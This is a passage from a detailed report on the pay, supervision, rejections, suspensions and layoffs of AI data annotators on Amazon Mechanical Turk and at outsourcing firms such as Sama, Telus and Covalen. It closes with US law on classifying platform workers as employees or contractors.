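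The survey respondents may also have misremembered. Errors about time would probably have made their wages look too low, since *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) cites a finding that workers overestimated the time they spent on tasks by 38%. But respondents could have exaggerated their pay if they thought of a good week when asked about a typical one.

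Hara and colleagues counted every minute between accepting a HIT and submitting or returning it, including time away from the screen. Their figures are therefore probably somewhat low, while the ILO's American figures are probably high for the average account holder. An experienced American around 2017 may well have made $5 or $6 an hour, but a newcomer or a worker in India would more likely have made about $2. To separate the effects of sample and method, researchers would have had to survey a group of workers and log the same group's activity in the same week.

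### Figures from 2023 onwards

The more recent paper *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* reports the lowest hourly rate at which Mechanical Turk workers said they would do a task. The 148 responses left after removing spam and incomplete ones had a mean of $13.72 and a median of $12. These figures don't measure what workers earned. A worker who accepted only tasks paying $12 an hour, but spent half her time looking for them, would have had an effective wage of $6 an hour.

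The same paper states in the present tense that the mean hourly wage on Mechanical Turk is $3.13 and the median is $1.77, although Hara and colleagues stopped collecting data in January 2017.

The ILO has since published data on online platform work in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the median income was $2.57 an hour and the mean $5.48, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025). These figures cover many kinds of online work and are not an estimate for Mechanical Turk, but the mean is again well above the median.

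Hourly pay on Mechanical Turk may have changed in the platform's last years as workers began to use chatbots. A worker who used a chatbot to write a two-minute answer in ten seconds would have earned far more per hour, as long as the requester approved it. Both log studies predate ChatGPT, so the wages they report are for people doing the work themselves.

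## How pay is set in outsourcing firms

An annotator at an outsourcing firm usually earns a monthly wage, so her payslip does not show the price of a label. The firm competes on price with vendors around the world to win clients, but it sets wages by what people nearby will accept. The difference between the price the client pays and the wages has to cover the firm's other costs and its profit.

### From the client's price to the payslip

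A vendor that charges by the hour uses that income to pay the annotator's gross wage and any employer's insurance or pension contributions. It also pays for quality analysts, team leaders and trainers, whose time may not be billed separately, and for rent, computers, software, sales staff and a head office. It pays annotators for some hours that it doesn't bill to the client. If a client pays $10 for each hour of labelling, and an annotator spends seven hours of a nine-hour shift labelling and two in training, the vendor receives $70, or $7.78 for each hour it pays her. The annotator pays income tax and social insurance out of her gross wage, and may receive a bonus.

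The accounts of TaskUs, a listed vendor, show roughly how client revenue is divided. The company reported revenue of $1.184 billion for 2025, and edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings, puts its cost of services at $736 million. Delivering the work therefore cost about $62 of every $100 from clients. Another $21 was adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. Most of the remaining $17 presumably went on administration and sales. The $62 includes costs other than wages. When the cost of services rose in late 2025, TaskUs' finance chief attributed the increase to new sites, hiring and training as well as pay and benefits, according to MarketBeat. The figures also cover customer support and moderation, so the split for data work alone could be different.

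*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sama set wages in East Africa. One senior manager estimated that Sama paid 10–15% above the market rate for outsourcing firms, and another said the goal for entry-level jobs was 20% above it. Managers also said that at any time about 40,000 people had applied for work, 2,000 had finished the introductory course and 1,000 former workers were waiting for a new project. Sama employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in the region, so it could fill its jobs without raising wages when clients paid it a good price.

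Competition limits what outsourcing firms can charge. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) cites an experienced data worker, now running her own firm, who saw new companies quote very low rates to win projects. Tattle, an organisation that produces datasets and tries to pay contributors more than the minimum wage, often found that funders considered its bids expensive.

### What OpenAI paid Sama

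The best-documented case is Sama's work for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, is based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, about three dozen Sama employees in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that could detect such material. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early.

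Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. CBS News also reviewed documents that gave this hourly price per worker, and Sama used the same figure when it defended the price. In a separate pilot, Sama charged OpenAI $787.50 for collecting 1,400 images, which equals exactly 63 hours at $12.50.

Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior labellers. They earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Perrigo reports that an agent working nine-hour shifts earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 by exceeding every target. Quality analysts could earn up to $2. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

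The salary and the explicit-content bonus came to about $240 a month, or $1.23 an hour for five nine-hour shifts a week (195 hours in an average month). The $1.32 figure must therefore include some commission or be based on slightly fewer hours.

The number of hours OpenAI paid for is less certain. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Thirty-six people working 45 hours a week would have used up those hours in ten weeks, but the contracts were meant to run for about a year. The teams may have worked on the project only part of the time, or Sama may have billed for fewer hours than its staff worked. In the second case, Sama earned less than $12.50 for each hour worked, and the workers received a larger share of that income than the hourly rates suggest.

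### Sama's reply

Sama disputed much of this. It told TIME that workers had to label 70 passages per shift, not the 150 to 250 that three employees had described, and that they could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also denied that counselling took place only in groups, saying that licensed therapists offered individual sessions too and were available at any time. It said the $12.50 covered all costs, including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of the labellers and of the quality analysts and team leaders assigned full time to the project.

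In a second statement, given to the news site Quartz and reproduced in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), Sama said it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month. It said this was nearly double what other content moderation firms in East Africa paid, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and "well above the living wage". It also said that workers received full meals and had access to counselling, meditation, prayer, nursing and gaming facilities, and that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour.

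The hourly value of that range depends on whether breaks count as working time:

| Hours | Per month | $210 a month | $323 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nine-hour shifts, five days a week | 195 | $1.08 an hour | $1.66 an hour |
| 37.4 hours a week, excluding breaks | 162 | $1.30 an hour | $1.99 an hour |

The second row uses the weekly limit that Sama (2022) gave for its content moderators, who also had an hour and a half of breaks a day. On that basis, Sama's monthly range works out to almost the same hourly pay as the $1.32 to $2 it was disputing, although Sama did not make clear whether the monthly figures were before or after tax. The range is also hard to reconcile with the claim of up to $3.74 an hour, which would come to about $600 a month even on the shorter hours. Senior staff may have earned that much, but if so, the monthly range did not include them.

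The American comparison is less useful. Even if the bottom of the range is $1.30 an hour, the higher of the two values, a dollar would have to buy about 23 times as much in Nairobi as in the United States for that pay to match $30. Sama did not explain how it reached the $30 figure.

### The worker's share

An agent who took home $1.32 an hour received 11% of the $12.50 hourly price, and an analyst on $2 received 16%. On Mechanical Turk, workers got 83% of what requesters paid at the basic fee, which would have been $10.42 of the same $12.50.

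The two percentages measure different things, because Amazon's bill did not include the cost of a requester's own staff, and workers supplied their own computers, electricity and internet connections. At Sama, the client's price covered supervision, equipment and employees' benefits.

The $12.50 hourly price also covered other people's wages. Suppose OpenAI paid only for agents' hours, and every ten agents had two quality analysts and one team leader. Ten agent-hours would have brought in $125. If the agents took home $1.32 an hour each, the analysts $2 and the team leader $3.74, the team would have received $20.94, or 17% of the price. Even under this assumption, the other 83% would have gone on taxes, benefits, premises, equipment, other overheads and profit. Sama has not published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how large the profit was.

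A high share does not guarantee good pay. A worker who gets 83% of $1.60 earns $1.33, about the same as the Sama agent who got 11% of $12.50. How much a worker has left after work expenses and whether she gets anything when she is ill matter more to her than the percentage.

The low share weakens the argument that clients could not afford to pay workers more. Raising an agent's take-home pay by half, to $1.98, would have added 66 cents to an hourly price of $12.50, or about 5%, before any extra tax. A vendor might still hesitate to raise pay unless its competitors did too, because Muldoon and colleagues point out that small differences in price can move a contract to another country. The vendor may also have investors to satisfy. Sama raised $70 million in one funding round, and late-stage investors typically aim to triple their money on successful companies in about six years. Sama's managers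 said the main backers in that round, which included a pension fund and a development fund, would accept lower margins than most investors would.

### Targets and unpaid hours

Output targets can turn a salary into something close to a piece rate. Suppose an annotator earns $12 for a nine-hour day and has to label 120 images, or ten cents an image and $1.33 an hour. If the images are difficult and she has to stay two extra hours without pay to finish, the vendor still pays ten cents an image, but her hourly wage falls to $1.09. A fast worker on Mechanical Turk could have labelled 150 images at the same rate and earned $15. The annotator would still earn $12 for that output unless she got a bonus, so her hourly wage falls when she works slowly without her being fully rewarded for working fast.

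Sama paid slightly more for better performance. On the OpenAI project, an agent who exceeded every target earned about 9% more than the lowest hourly rate.

Some Sama workers worked unpaid hours in 2023. Muldoon and colleagues heard that team leaders could expect people who missed their daily target to stay an extra hour without pay. Someone who fell behind all week might have to come in for five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Working 50 hours for 45 hours' pay lowers the hourly wage by 10%. Workers again described unpaid overtime to Fairwork in the follow-up assessment, before Sama changed its policy to count such time as paid.

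OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for managing pay. But many Sama managers told Muldoon and colleagues that they enforced a strict regime because they believed clients would demand it. Both accounts could be true, because a client can put pressure on managers without setting a quota, by comparing how much work different vendors deliver for the money.

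### Sama and the living wage

A minimum wage is the lowest pay the law allows, while a living wage is an estimate of what people need. Sama says it estimates living wages with the Anker method, which adds up the cost of food, housing, health care, education and other essentials for a worker and her family, plus an amount for emergencies.

Sama calculated Kenya's living wage for 2022 at 27,469 shillings ($201) a month. The pay range it gave Quartz started at 26,600 shillings, so the lowest-paid workers in that range earned slightly less than the living wage. Sama had claimed to pay content moderators twice the living wage, which would have been almost 55,000 shillings a month at the 2022 figure.

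Basic pay fell further short of Sama's benchmarks. Muldoon and colleagues saw a Kenyan payslip for 23,805 shillings, 87% of Sama's target, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. In Uganda, the lowest-paid workers reported basic salaries of 620,000 to 800,000 Ugandan shillings, while Sama recommended 819,495 in Gulu and 877,072 in Kampala. One manager said that everyone reached the benchmark once the company included benefits and average bonuses. But workers can't rely on receiving the average bonus, and they lose explicit-content bonuses when a project ends. After Sama ended its work for OpenAI, most of the team moved to lower-paid work without the $70 explicit-content bonus.

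Sama raised basic pay after this research, and Fairwork (2023) awarded it both points for pay, one for the minimum wage and one for the living wage. In the follow-up, Fairwork confirmed that pay was above the legal minimum but withdrew the living-wage point because Sama's estimate of food costs left out dependants. At a hypothetical 6,000 shillings a person, leaving out two dependants would make the estimate 12,000 shillings too low for a family with one earner.

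In August 2025, Sama raised its lowest monthly salaries:

| Location | Previous minimum | New minimum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 30,120 KES | 30,805 KES ($238) | 2.3% |
| Kampala, Uganda | 877,072 UGX | 918,482 UGX ($266) | 4.7% |
| Gulu, Uganda | 819,495 UGX | 850,814 UGX ($247) | 3.8% |

The previous Ugandan minimums exactly matched Sama's living-wage calculations for 2022, so they had not risen with living costs since then. Fairwork found that the new minimums were still below independent estimates that allow for dependants. One Sama worker said he had to borrow to meet his needs even after a recent pay rise.

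Unpaid gaps between contracts lower these incomes further. A Kenyan worker who earns the new minimum for ten months and spends two unpaid between contracts averages 25,671 shillings a month over the year, less than Sama's living wage for 2022. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes a former moderator at a large US-based vendor in Nairobi who repeatedly spent months between contracts and struggled to pay for rent and food.

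Even so, a job at Sama may be better than the alternatives. Muldoon and colleagues cite a randomised trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average over three years than those who did not. Sama has advertised much larger gains, such as a 2.2-fold rise in earnings for people who joined in 2022, but that figure is based on the same people's earnings before and after they were hired, and some of them would have found other work anyway. The trial is better evidence because it had a control group. Its result is compatible with Sama paying less than a living wage, since the alternatives could be even worse.

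### Pay bands among African data workers

The questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues gives a wider, if rough, picture of monthly pay. Fifty-eight people answered the question:

| Monthly pay | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 5 | 9% |
| $100 to $250 | 8 | 14% |
| $251 to $500 | 34 | 59% |
| $501 to $1,000 | 9 | 16% |
| Preferred not to say | 2 | 3% |

The first three bands contain 47 people, so 81% earned $500 or less. Pidoux and colleagues report 72.4%, or 42 people, which leaves out the five who earned under $100. Among the 56 who disclosed their pay, the share is 84%.

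At least 47 respondents earned less than the Kenyan average of $590 a month, and some of those in the $501 to $1,000 band may have too. Low pay was also the most common complaint in the questionnaire, named by 56 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work.

Pay varied most at Sama, which had employed all nine people who earned more than $500 as well as the lowest earners. Seven of the eight respondents from Majorel were in the $251 to $500 band, and the two from CloudFactory earned less than $250. The bands are not adjusted for hours worked, and because nearly all the respondents were content moderators, people who only label images could have earned less.

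### Other employers and platforms

BehanBox's *data work under big tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026) describes a worker who moved from Sama to CloudFactory expecting better pay but was paid less. The new job came with monthly contracts and no medical cover, and it paid no more than 24,000 shillings because anything above that would have been taxable. That limit is 78% of Sama's current minimum. The account gives no date for the job, and CloudFactory has since offered longer contracts on new projects.

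WageIndicator surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers with the Data Labelers Association in 2026. In the previous month, men had earned an average of 26,107 shillings and women 21,850 from their main platform or outsourcing firm. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 72% of the men and 94% of the women earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women reached its "Living Tariff", which covers living expenses plus self-employed people's costs, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. For someone whose employer provides a desk and a computer, this is a harder test than a living wage. The preliminary results combine platform workers with employees, so they don't show which group was better off.

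Fairwork's ratings allow a limited comparison. In 2025, only 4 of the 16 online work platforms it assessed met its minimum-wage standard, according to *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, though some of the other 12 may have failed only for lack of evidence. Sama met the equivalent standard for its employees in Kenya and Uganda.

Pay at vendors elsewhere is much less well documented. Even for Kenya, WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* calls the lack of earnings data an important research gap. Based on the available figures, hourly pay at Sama is close to what Indian workers reported earning on Mechanical Turk in 2017, and well below the American figure. Where workers live may therefore affect their hourly pay more than whether they are employees. Employment more clearly affects their benefits and how steady their income is during a contract.

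In the table, an asterisk marks weak data: a few interviews, a self-selected sample, or an hourly figure that depends on assumed hours.

| | Mechanical Turk | Outsourcing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Median of about $2 in logs from 2014–2017; $5.63 for Americans and $1.67 for Indians in a 2017 survey, including unpaid time | Sama in Kenya: about $1.32 to $2 after tax in 2021–2022\*; minimum of about $1.22 in 2025, assuming a 45-hour week\* |
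| Volatility | No guaranteed income; earnings depended on the HITs available\* | Steady basic wage during a contract; no pay on the bench, sometimes for months\* |
| Unpaid time | About a quarter of working time | Unpaid overtime to meet targets at Sama, amount unknown\* |
| Benefits | No sick pay, paid leave or health insurance | Paid leave and health insurance for fixed-term staff at Sama, but not casual staff; no medical cover in one account of CloudFactory\* |

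## How work is checked, refused and ended

Requesters on Mechanical Turk decided whether to pay for each HIT, and their decisions also affected which HITs a worker could do next. A vendor's managers can make an annotator redo a wrong label, watch how fast she works and let her contract run out, but they don't normally withhold her wages over the mistake.

### Approval and rejection on Mechanical Turk

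Workers could see each HIT's description, reward, time limit and requester, and could preview the HIT before accepting it. The requester could later reject a worker's answer without explaining why.

A requester with thousands of answers could use software to compare several people's attempts at the same HIT. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) paid workers to copy the alcoholic drinks from pictures of grocery receipts, and the workers got 89% of the items right. They calculate that having two people copy each item, and a third whenever the first two disagreed, would have raised accuracy to 96.6% and the cost of each item from about 3 cents to 7 cents.

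This method improves the data, but it can be unfair to careful workers if requesters also use it to decide whom to pay. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question and the requester rejects anyone the other two outvote. If the other two are each independently wrong 11% of the time, both will be wrong in about 1.2% of cases (0.11 × 0.11). A worker who never makes a mistake would still have about 12 of every 1,000 HITs rejected.

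Amazon kept score as well. For each worker it calculated an approval rate:

approval rate = approved HITs ÷ (approved HITs + rejected HITs)

Requesters could close their HITs to anyone below a chosen approval rate, often 95%. They could also restrict HITs to workers with the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awarded using a statistical method it did not explain. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) reports that most workers never got it, even after tens of thousands of approved HITs, and that the group had not heard of a new Master since 2019. Out-of-date records could also limit access to work. One worker updated her account immediately after moving from Virginia to California, but 16 months later Amazon still listed her in Virginia, which affected the studies she could join.

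### Mass rejections

Suppose a worker with 2,000 approvals and no rejections does 150 HITs for a new requester, who rejects them all in one day. Her approval rate falls from 100% to 93%:

2,000 ÷ 2,150 = 93%

At 20 cents a HIT, she has lost $30, as well as access to every HIT with a 95% threshold. To get back to 95%, she needs another 850 approvals, which would bring her total to 3,000 HITs and make the 150 rejections 5% of it. Getting back to 99% takes 12,850 more approvals. At three minutes a HIT, that is about 43 hours of work to reach 95% and 640 to reach 99%. Turkopticon reports that workers often had to take the worst-paid tasks in the meantime.

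The same 150 rejections would have lowered the approval rate of a worker with 50,000 approvals only to 99.7%. Mass rejections therefore did the most damage to workers with short records, who also had the least experience spotting bad requesters.

In one account that Turkopticon collected, a requester rejected all 57 HITs that a worker had submitted to it, and the worker's approval rate fell to 96%. The instructions did not cover doubtful cases, such as whether to label a tiger in a blurry picture. The worker asked several times what had gone wrong but had received no reply after about six weeks. Another worker had completed thousands of HITs in the six months since a mass rejection, but their approval rate had still not returned to 99%.

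Turkopticon calls mass rejections "all too common" but gives no count. Hara and colleagues found a rejection rate of 0.6% in their logs. This does not disprove Turkopticon's claim, because rejections can be rare across the site and still ruin one worker's record in an afternoon.

Turkopticon considers most mass rejections dishonest, since it is very unlikely that everyone did bad work. Benson and colleagues describe one such trick, in which a requester posts real work as an unpaid trial, implies that successful applicants will get paid tasks, and rejects every answer. But a requester could also reject every answer because of a mistake in its answer key, and workers would have no way to tell the difference.

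In Turkopticon's petition *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, which gathered 1,000 signatures, workers asked Amazon to limit how many of these rejections counted towards the approval rate, and suggested ten a day. With that cap, the worker in the example would still have lost her $30, but her rate would have fallen only to 99.5% (2,000 ÷ 2,010). The cap would also have protected someone who submitted hundreds of random answers in a day, although the requester could still have refused to pay for them. Workers also asked Amazon to work out solutions with their forums. After delivering the petition, Turkopticon said it was "still fighting this battle".

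### Did reviews of requesters work?

Lilly Irani and Six Silberman founded Turkopticon as a review site. Its browser add-on showed workers how others had rated a requester for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness. By November 2013, 8,734 workers had reviewed 23,031 requesters. Turkopticon became a worker-led organisation in 2019.

The reviews were open to doubt because they were anonymous and nobody checked them. Workers also had a selfish reason not to praise a good requester, since other workers might then take all the HITs. Benson and colleagues therefore ran one field experiment to test whether reviews influenced workers and another to test whether the reviews were accurate.

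In the first experiment, the researchers opened 36 requester accounts under ordinary names such as Mark Kelly. Using samples of real Turkopticon reviews, they gave 12 accounts good reviews and another 12 bad reviews, and left the other 12 unrated. Over three days they posted the receipt task from each account in turn, for an hour at a time, always paying 20 cents.

Compared with requesters who had bad reviews, those with good reviews received work 84% faster and unrated requesters received it 36% faster. Quality hardly differed, with 61% to 63% of submissions in each group containing no errors. The speed estimates exclude the last 12 hours because, on the third afternoon, a worker noticed similarities between the accounts and warned others on Reddit that the reviews looked fake.

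The researchers write in their introduction that well-reviewed requesters recruited workers about 50% faster than unrated ones, but their detailed results imply about 35% (1.84 ÷ 1.36). The 50% figure seems to be how much faster unrated requesters recruited than badly reviewed ones across all three days.

Bad reviews slowed requesters down but did not stop them from getting work done. When researchers asked 100 workers how they chose among unfamiliar requesters, 55 mentioned Turkopticon, so many of the others may never have seen its ratings.

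In the second experiment, a research assistant selected HITs in random order from requesters with good, bad or no reviews. A second assistant did the HITs without knowing the ratings, so could not try harder for requesters with a better reputation.

| Requester's reviews | HITs done | Rejected | Average days to a decision | Average hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 223 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.7 | $2.83 |
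| None | 164 | 7 (4.3%) | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | 211 | 15 (7.1%) | 3.7 | $1.99 |

The wages cover 482 of the 598 HITs. The researchers' text gives slightly different rejection rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 7.5%. Because there were so few rejections, only the difference between good and bad requesters is statistically clear.

Rejections explain about a fifth of the wage gap between requesters with good and bad reviews, and longer tasks explain the rest. Both groups advertised an average of about 28 cents a HIT, but a typical HIT took about five minutes for a well-reviewed requester and nearly ten for a badly reviewed one. Workers could not have learned this from the advertised reward, so the reviews gave them useful information.

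Turkopticon's servers failed seven times in about a year, which let the researchers see how workers behaved without its reviews. During the outages, workers did less work for well-rated requesters who seldom posted and more for well-rated requesters they probably already knew. Badly rated requesters saw little change. The reviews seem to have done more to help small, honest requesters find workers than to punish bad requesters. Workers could not use a review to reverse a rejection.

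### Suspended accounts

A suspension stopped a worker from doing any HITs. In May 2024, Amazon began suspending some American workers over supposed problems with their Amazon Payments accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*. A larger wave followed in late August. By the end of the first week of September, 305 people had reported suspensions to Turkopticon, which had confirmed 146 reinstatements when the article appeared.

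Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and was fully resolved. It disputed the reinstatement figures and the dates, but would not say when the suspensions had started. Turkopticon heard only from workers who knew about it, so the true number was probably higher than 305. Some of the other 159 may also have got their accounts back without reporting it.

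Workers had trouble finding anyone who could help. Amazon's customer service departments passed them back and forth or told them to open new accounts, which Amazon's own rules prohibited. Amazon then banned two workers who had followed this advice. One 68-year-old man who lived mainly on his Mechanical Turk earnings could not buy food or pay his rent.

Workers sometimes got better results by organising. After an earlier wave of suspensions in January 2024, workers and Amazon spent two weeks trying to find the cause. When the workers met as a group, they traced the suspensions to a particular task within half an hour. In another case, Amazon's software flagged a woman because she and her son were working on the same wifi network, and she lost access to her account and earnings for two weeks. Amazon did not answer her appeal. It reinvestigated and admitted its mistake only after Turkopticon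 approached it.

### Supervision in an outsourcing firm

At a vendor, annotators often know the team leaders who set their daily targets and the quality analysts who check their work. The analysts' findings can count towards an accuracy score, which may affect an annotator's bonus or chances of another contract.

Accuracy scores can be unfair when the samples are small. Suppose an annotator gets 96% of her images right, the project requires 95%, and an analyst checks 50 of her images each week. She would fall below the requirement about one week in three by chance, because just three errors in the sample would put her at 94%.

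Quotas limit how carefully annotators can work. On the OpenAI project, Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift would have allowed nearly eight minutes for each, ignoring breaks, while the employees' figures would have allowed between two and four.

Miceli and Posada investigated how this kind of control affects the data. Their research covered three platforms in Venezuela and the outsourcing firm in Argentina, and drew on 210 instruction documents and interviews with 41 data workers, six managers and eight machine-learning practitioners. They found that clients used instructions to impose their own classifications, and that poverty and dependence on the work left workers little choice but to obey. Software interfaces and performance measures further limited what workers could do.

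A carmaker might ask for labels on vehicles and pedestrians but forget about people pushing handcarts. An annotator who sees handcarts every day may know that neither label fits. If she raises the problem, she loses time she needs to meet her target, and she may look difficult to the people who decide on her next contract.

Clients have good reason to insist on one set of definitions, since a model learns little from labels that mean something different to each annotator. But when workers are afraid to ask questions, a mistake in the instructions can spread through the whole dataset. An outsourcing firm has an advantage here because its managers can talk to both the client and the staff, whereas software did much of the overseeing on the platforms. Miceli and Posada studied only one such firm, so they cannot show how often this helps.

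Confidentiality agreements can restrict people even after they leave. When Reuters reported on a layoff at the outsourcing company Telus in Barcelona, one current and one former employee would speak only anonymously because they had signed such agreements (*Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2000 jobs in Barcelona*, The Sun, Malaysia).

Sama workers in Kenya took a greater risk in early 2026 when they told Swedish journalists that they had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta later ended its contract with Sama, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. The order of events does not prove that Meta retaliated, but it may well discourage other workers from speaking out.

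### The closure of Mechanical Turk

News of the closure broke on 25 August 2026, 36 days before the site shut. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw a yellow banner announcing it, and that most workers Kauffman encountered heard from one another. Amazon sent a bulk email two days later.

Workers could not submit HITs after 30 September, and unfinished ones expired. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject submitted work and award bonuses, and Amazon said it would automatically approve anything they had not reviewed. A worker who submitted a HIT on the last day could therefore have waited a month for approval, and then until her next scheduled payment to be paid.

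Amazon paid workers for approved work but offered them nothing for lost future income. They can see their transaction histories until 28 January 2027, but the approval rates that some had spent months rebuilding no longer have any use.

### Layoffs at three vendors

Employers normally owe notice and redundancy pay when they close a workplace or cut jobs. The Telus layoff in Barcelona is an example. In April 2025, after Meta ended its contract, Telus emailed as many as 2,000 content moderators to put them on gardening leave, meaning they remained employed but did not work.

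Telus then negotiated terms for 2,059 redundancies with the workers' representatives, and 96% of staff approved the terms in an online vote. Each worker was to receive 33 days' pay for every year worked, up to 24 months' pay, according to Eurofound's *Telus, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2025). The estimated total was €22 million, an average of about €10,700 per worker. For two years, the workers would also have priority for new jobs at the company.

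About 300 workers at Covalen, a Dublin firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, lost their jobs in a round of redundancies that began in November 2025. The company offered only the legal minimum, which CWU's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) gives as two weeks' pay per year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Workers with less than two years' service got nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Some workers also complained that the company had not helped Asian colleagues whose visas or work permits might be at risk.

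A worker on €600 a week with three years' service would get seven weeks' pay, or €4,200, under Covalen's terms. Under the Telus formula, she would get 99 days' pay, which is about 14 weeks or €8,500. After one year, she would get nothing at Covalen and about €2,800 at Telus. Spanish and Irish law differ, so union bargaining may not explain the whole gap, but Covalen's workers were striking for union recognition as well as better severance pay.

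In April 2026, Covalen put another 720 jobs at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, The Journal reported. Managers told staff that the decision was "not performance-related". Meta had announced in March that it would rely more on AI and less on outside vendors. The union asked Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period that apparently made workers wait before moving to its other vendors. In May, members protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters, where a union official said outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition", according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*.

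On 16 April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi under Kenya's Employment Act, after failing to persuade Meta to keep the work there (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). The Next Web reports that the employees received six days' notice, a sixth of what Mechanical Turk workers had.

That November, Sama was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Any employees still owed wages or severance would have had to claim them from a company in liquidation, and their legal rights would have been worth less if it had no money to pay them.

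### What workers could contest, and before whom

Mechanical Turk workers had to take legal claims against Amazon to arbitration or a small claims court, whereas a vendor's employee can usually go to a labour court or tribunal. In Ireland, employers planning collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives and notify a government minister, according to a statement to parliament (Oireachtas, 2024). They must also give at least two weeks' notice. Employees who do not get the notice or pay they are owed can complain to the Workplace Relations Commission. After one business closed without warning, a commission adjudicator awarded an employee €3,222 for six weeks' missed notice (*Adjudication Officer Decision*). The case did not involve data work, but Covalen's employees can use the same procedure.

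Kenyan employees can challenge the redundancy itself. In June 2026, the country's employment court ruled that an employer must prove a job has genuinely become unnecessary, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026).

| Dispute | Mechanical Turk worker | Vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or returned work | The requester; no appeal to Amazon | Team leader or quality analyst; the client sets the standard |
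| Low approval rate or accuracy score | Nobody, unless the requester reversed a rejection | Managers, through any grievance procedure |
| Missing pay | Requester for rejected work; Amazon for balances, then arbitration or a small claims court | Employer, then a labour court or tribunal |
| Suspension or dismissal | Amazon's support staff, then arbitration | Employer, then a labour court or tribunal |
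| Non-renewal of a contract | Did not apply | Often nobody, because the contract has simply ended |
| Closure or redundancy | No right to severance | Labour court or tribunal, over notice, procedure and legal minimum pay |

A tribunal can enforce the legal minimum, but workers have to bargain for anything more, as they did at Telus. The client is usually not a party to either process, although Meta's decisions led to the layoffs at all three vendors.

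## Legal claims by platform workers

A contractor who thinks the law should treat her as an employee can sue for misclassification. If she wins, she may recover the minimum wage for past work. The closure of Mechanical Turk did not end such claims, because workers have two years under US federal law to claim unpaid wages, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. Someone who did HITs on the site's last day could bring a claim until September 2028 or 2029. However, the arbitration clause would send most claims against Amazon to a private arbitrator.

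### The federal "economic reality" test

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, protects only employees. Courts ask whether a worker is really in business for herself or depends economically on someone else for work. To decide this, federal appeals courts generally consider control, the opportunity for profit or loss, investment, skill and initiative, how permanent the relationship is, and whether the work is integral to the employer's business, according to the Federal Register's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024).

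The Department of Labor issues its own rule on how to weigh these factors. On 19 November 2026 it announced a new rule that rescinds the 2024 version and largely restores one from 2021, according to its *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026). The new rule puts more emphasis on two "core" factors, control and the opportunity for profit or loss (WisBusiness, *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification*, 2026). The department's February proposal (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026) also listed three secondary factors: skill, permanence, and whether the work is part of an "integrated unit of production".

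Here is how the five factors might apply to someone who labelled images on Mechanical Turk:

| Factor | Evidence that she was a contractor | Evidence that she was an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Control (core) | She chose her HITs and hours, and could use competing sites | Requesters wrote the instructions and judged the results; Amazon could cap her HITs or close her account |
| Profit or loss (core) | She could earn more by learning which requesters to avoid | She could not negotiate the reward, and had invested in little more than a computer |
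| Skill | Some HITs required a second language or specialist knowledge | Most labelling required little training |
| Permanence | Each HIT was a separate job that might take a minute | She might have used the site every day for years |
| Integrated production | A one-off opinion survey was separate from the requester's main business | Her labels were one step in building an AI developer's product |

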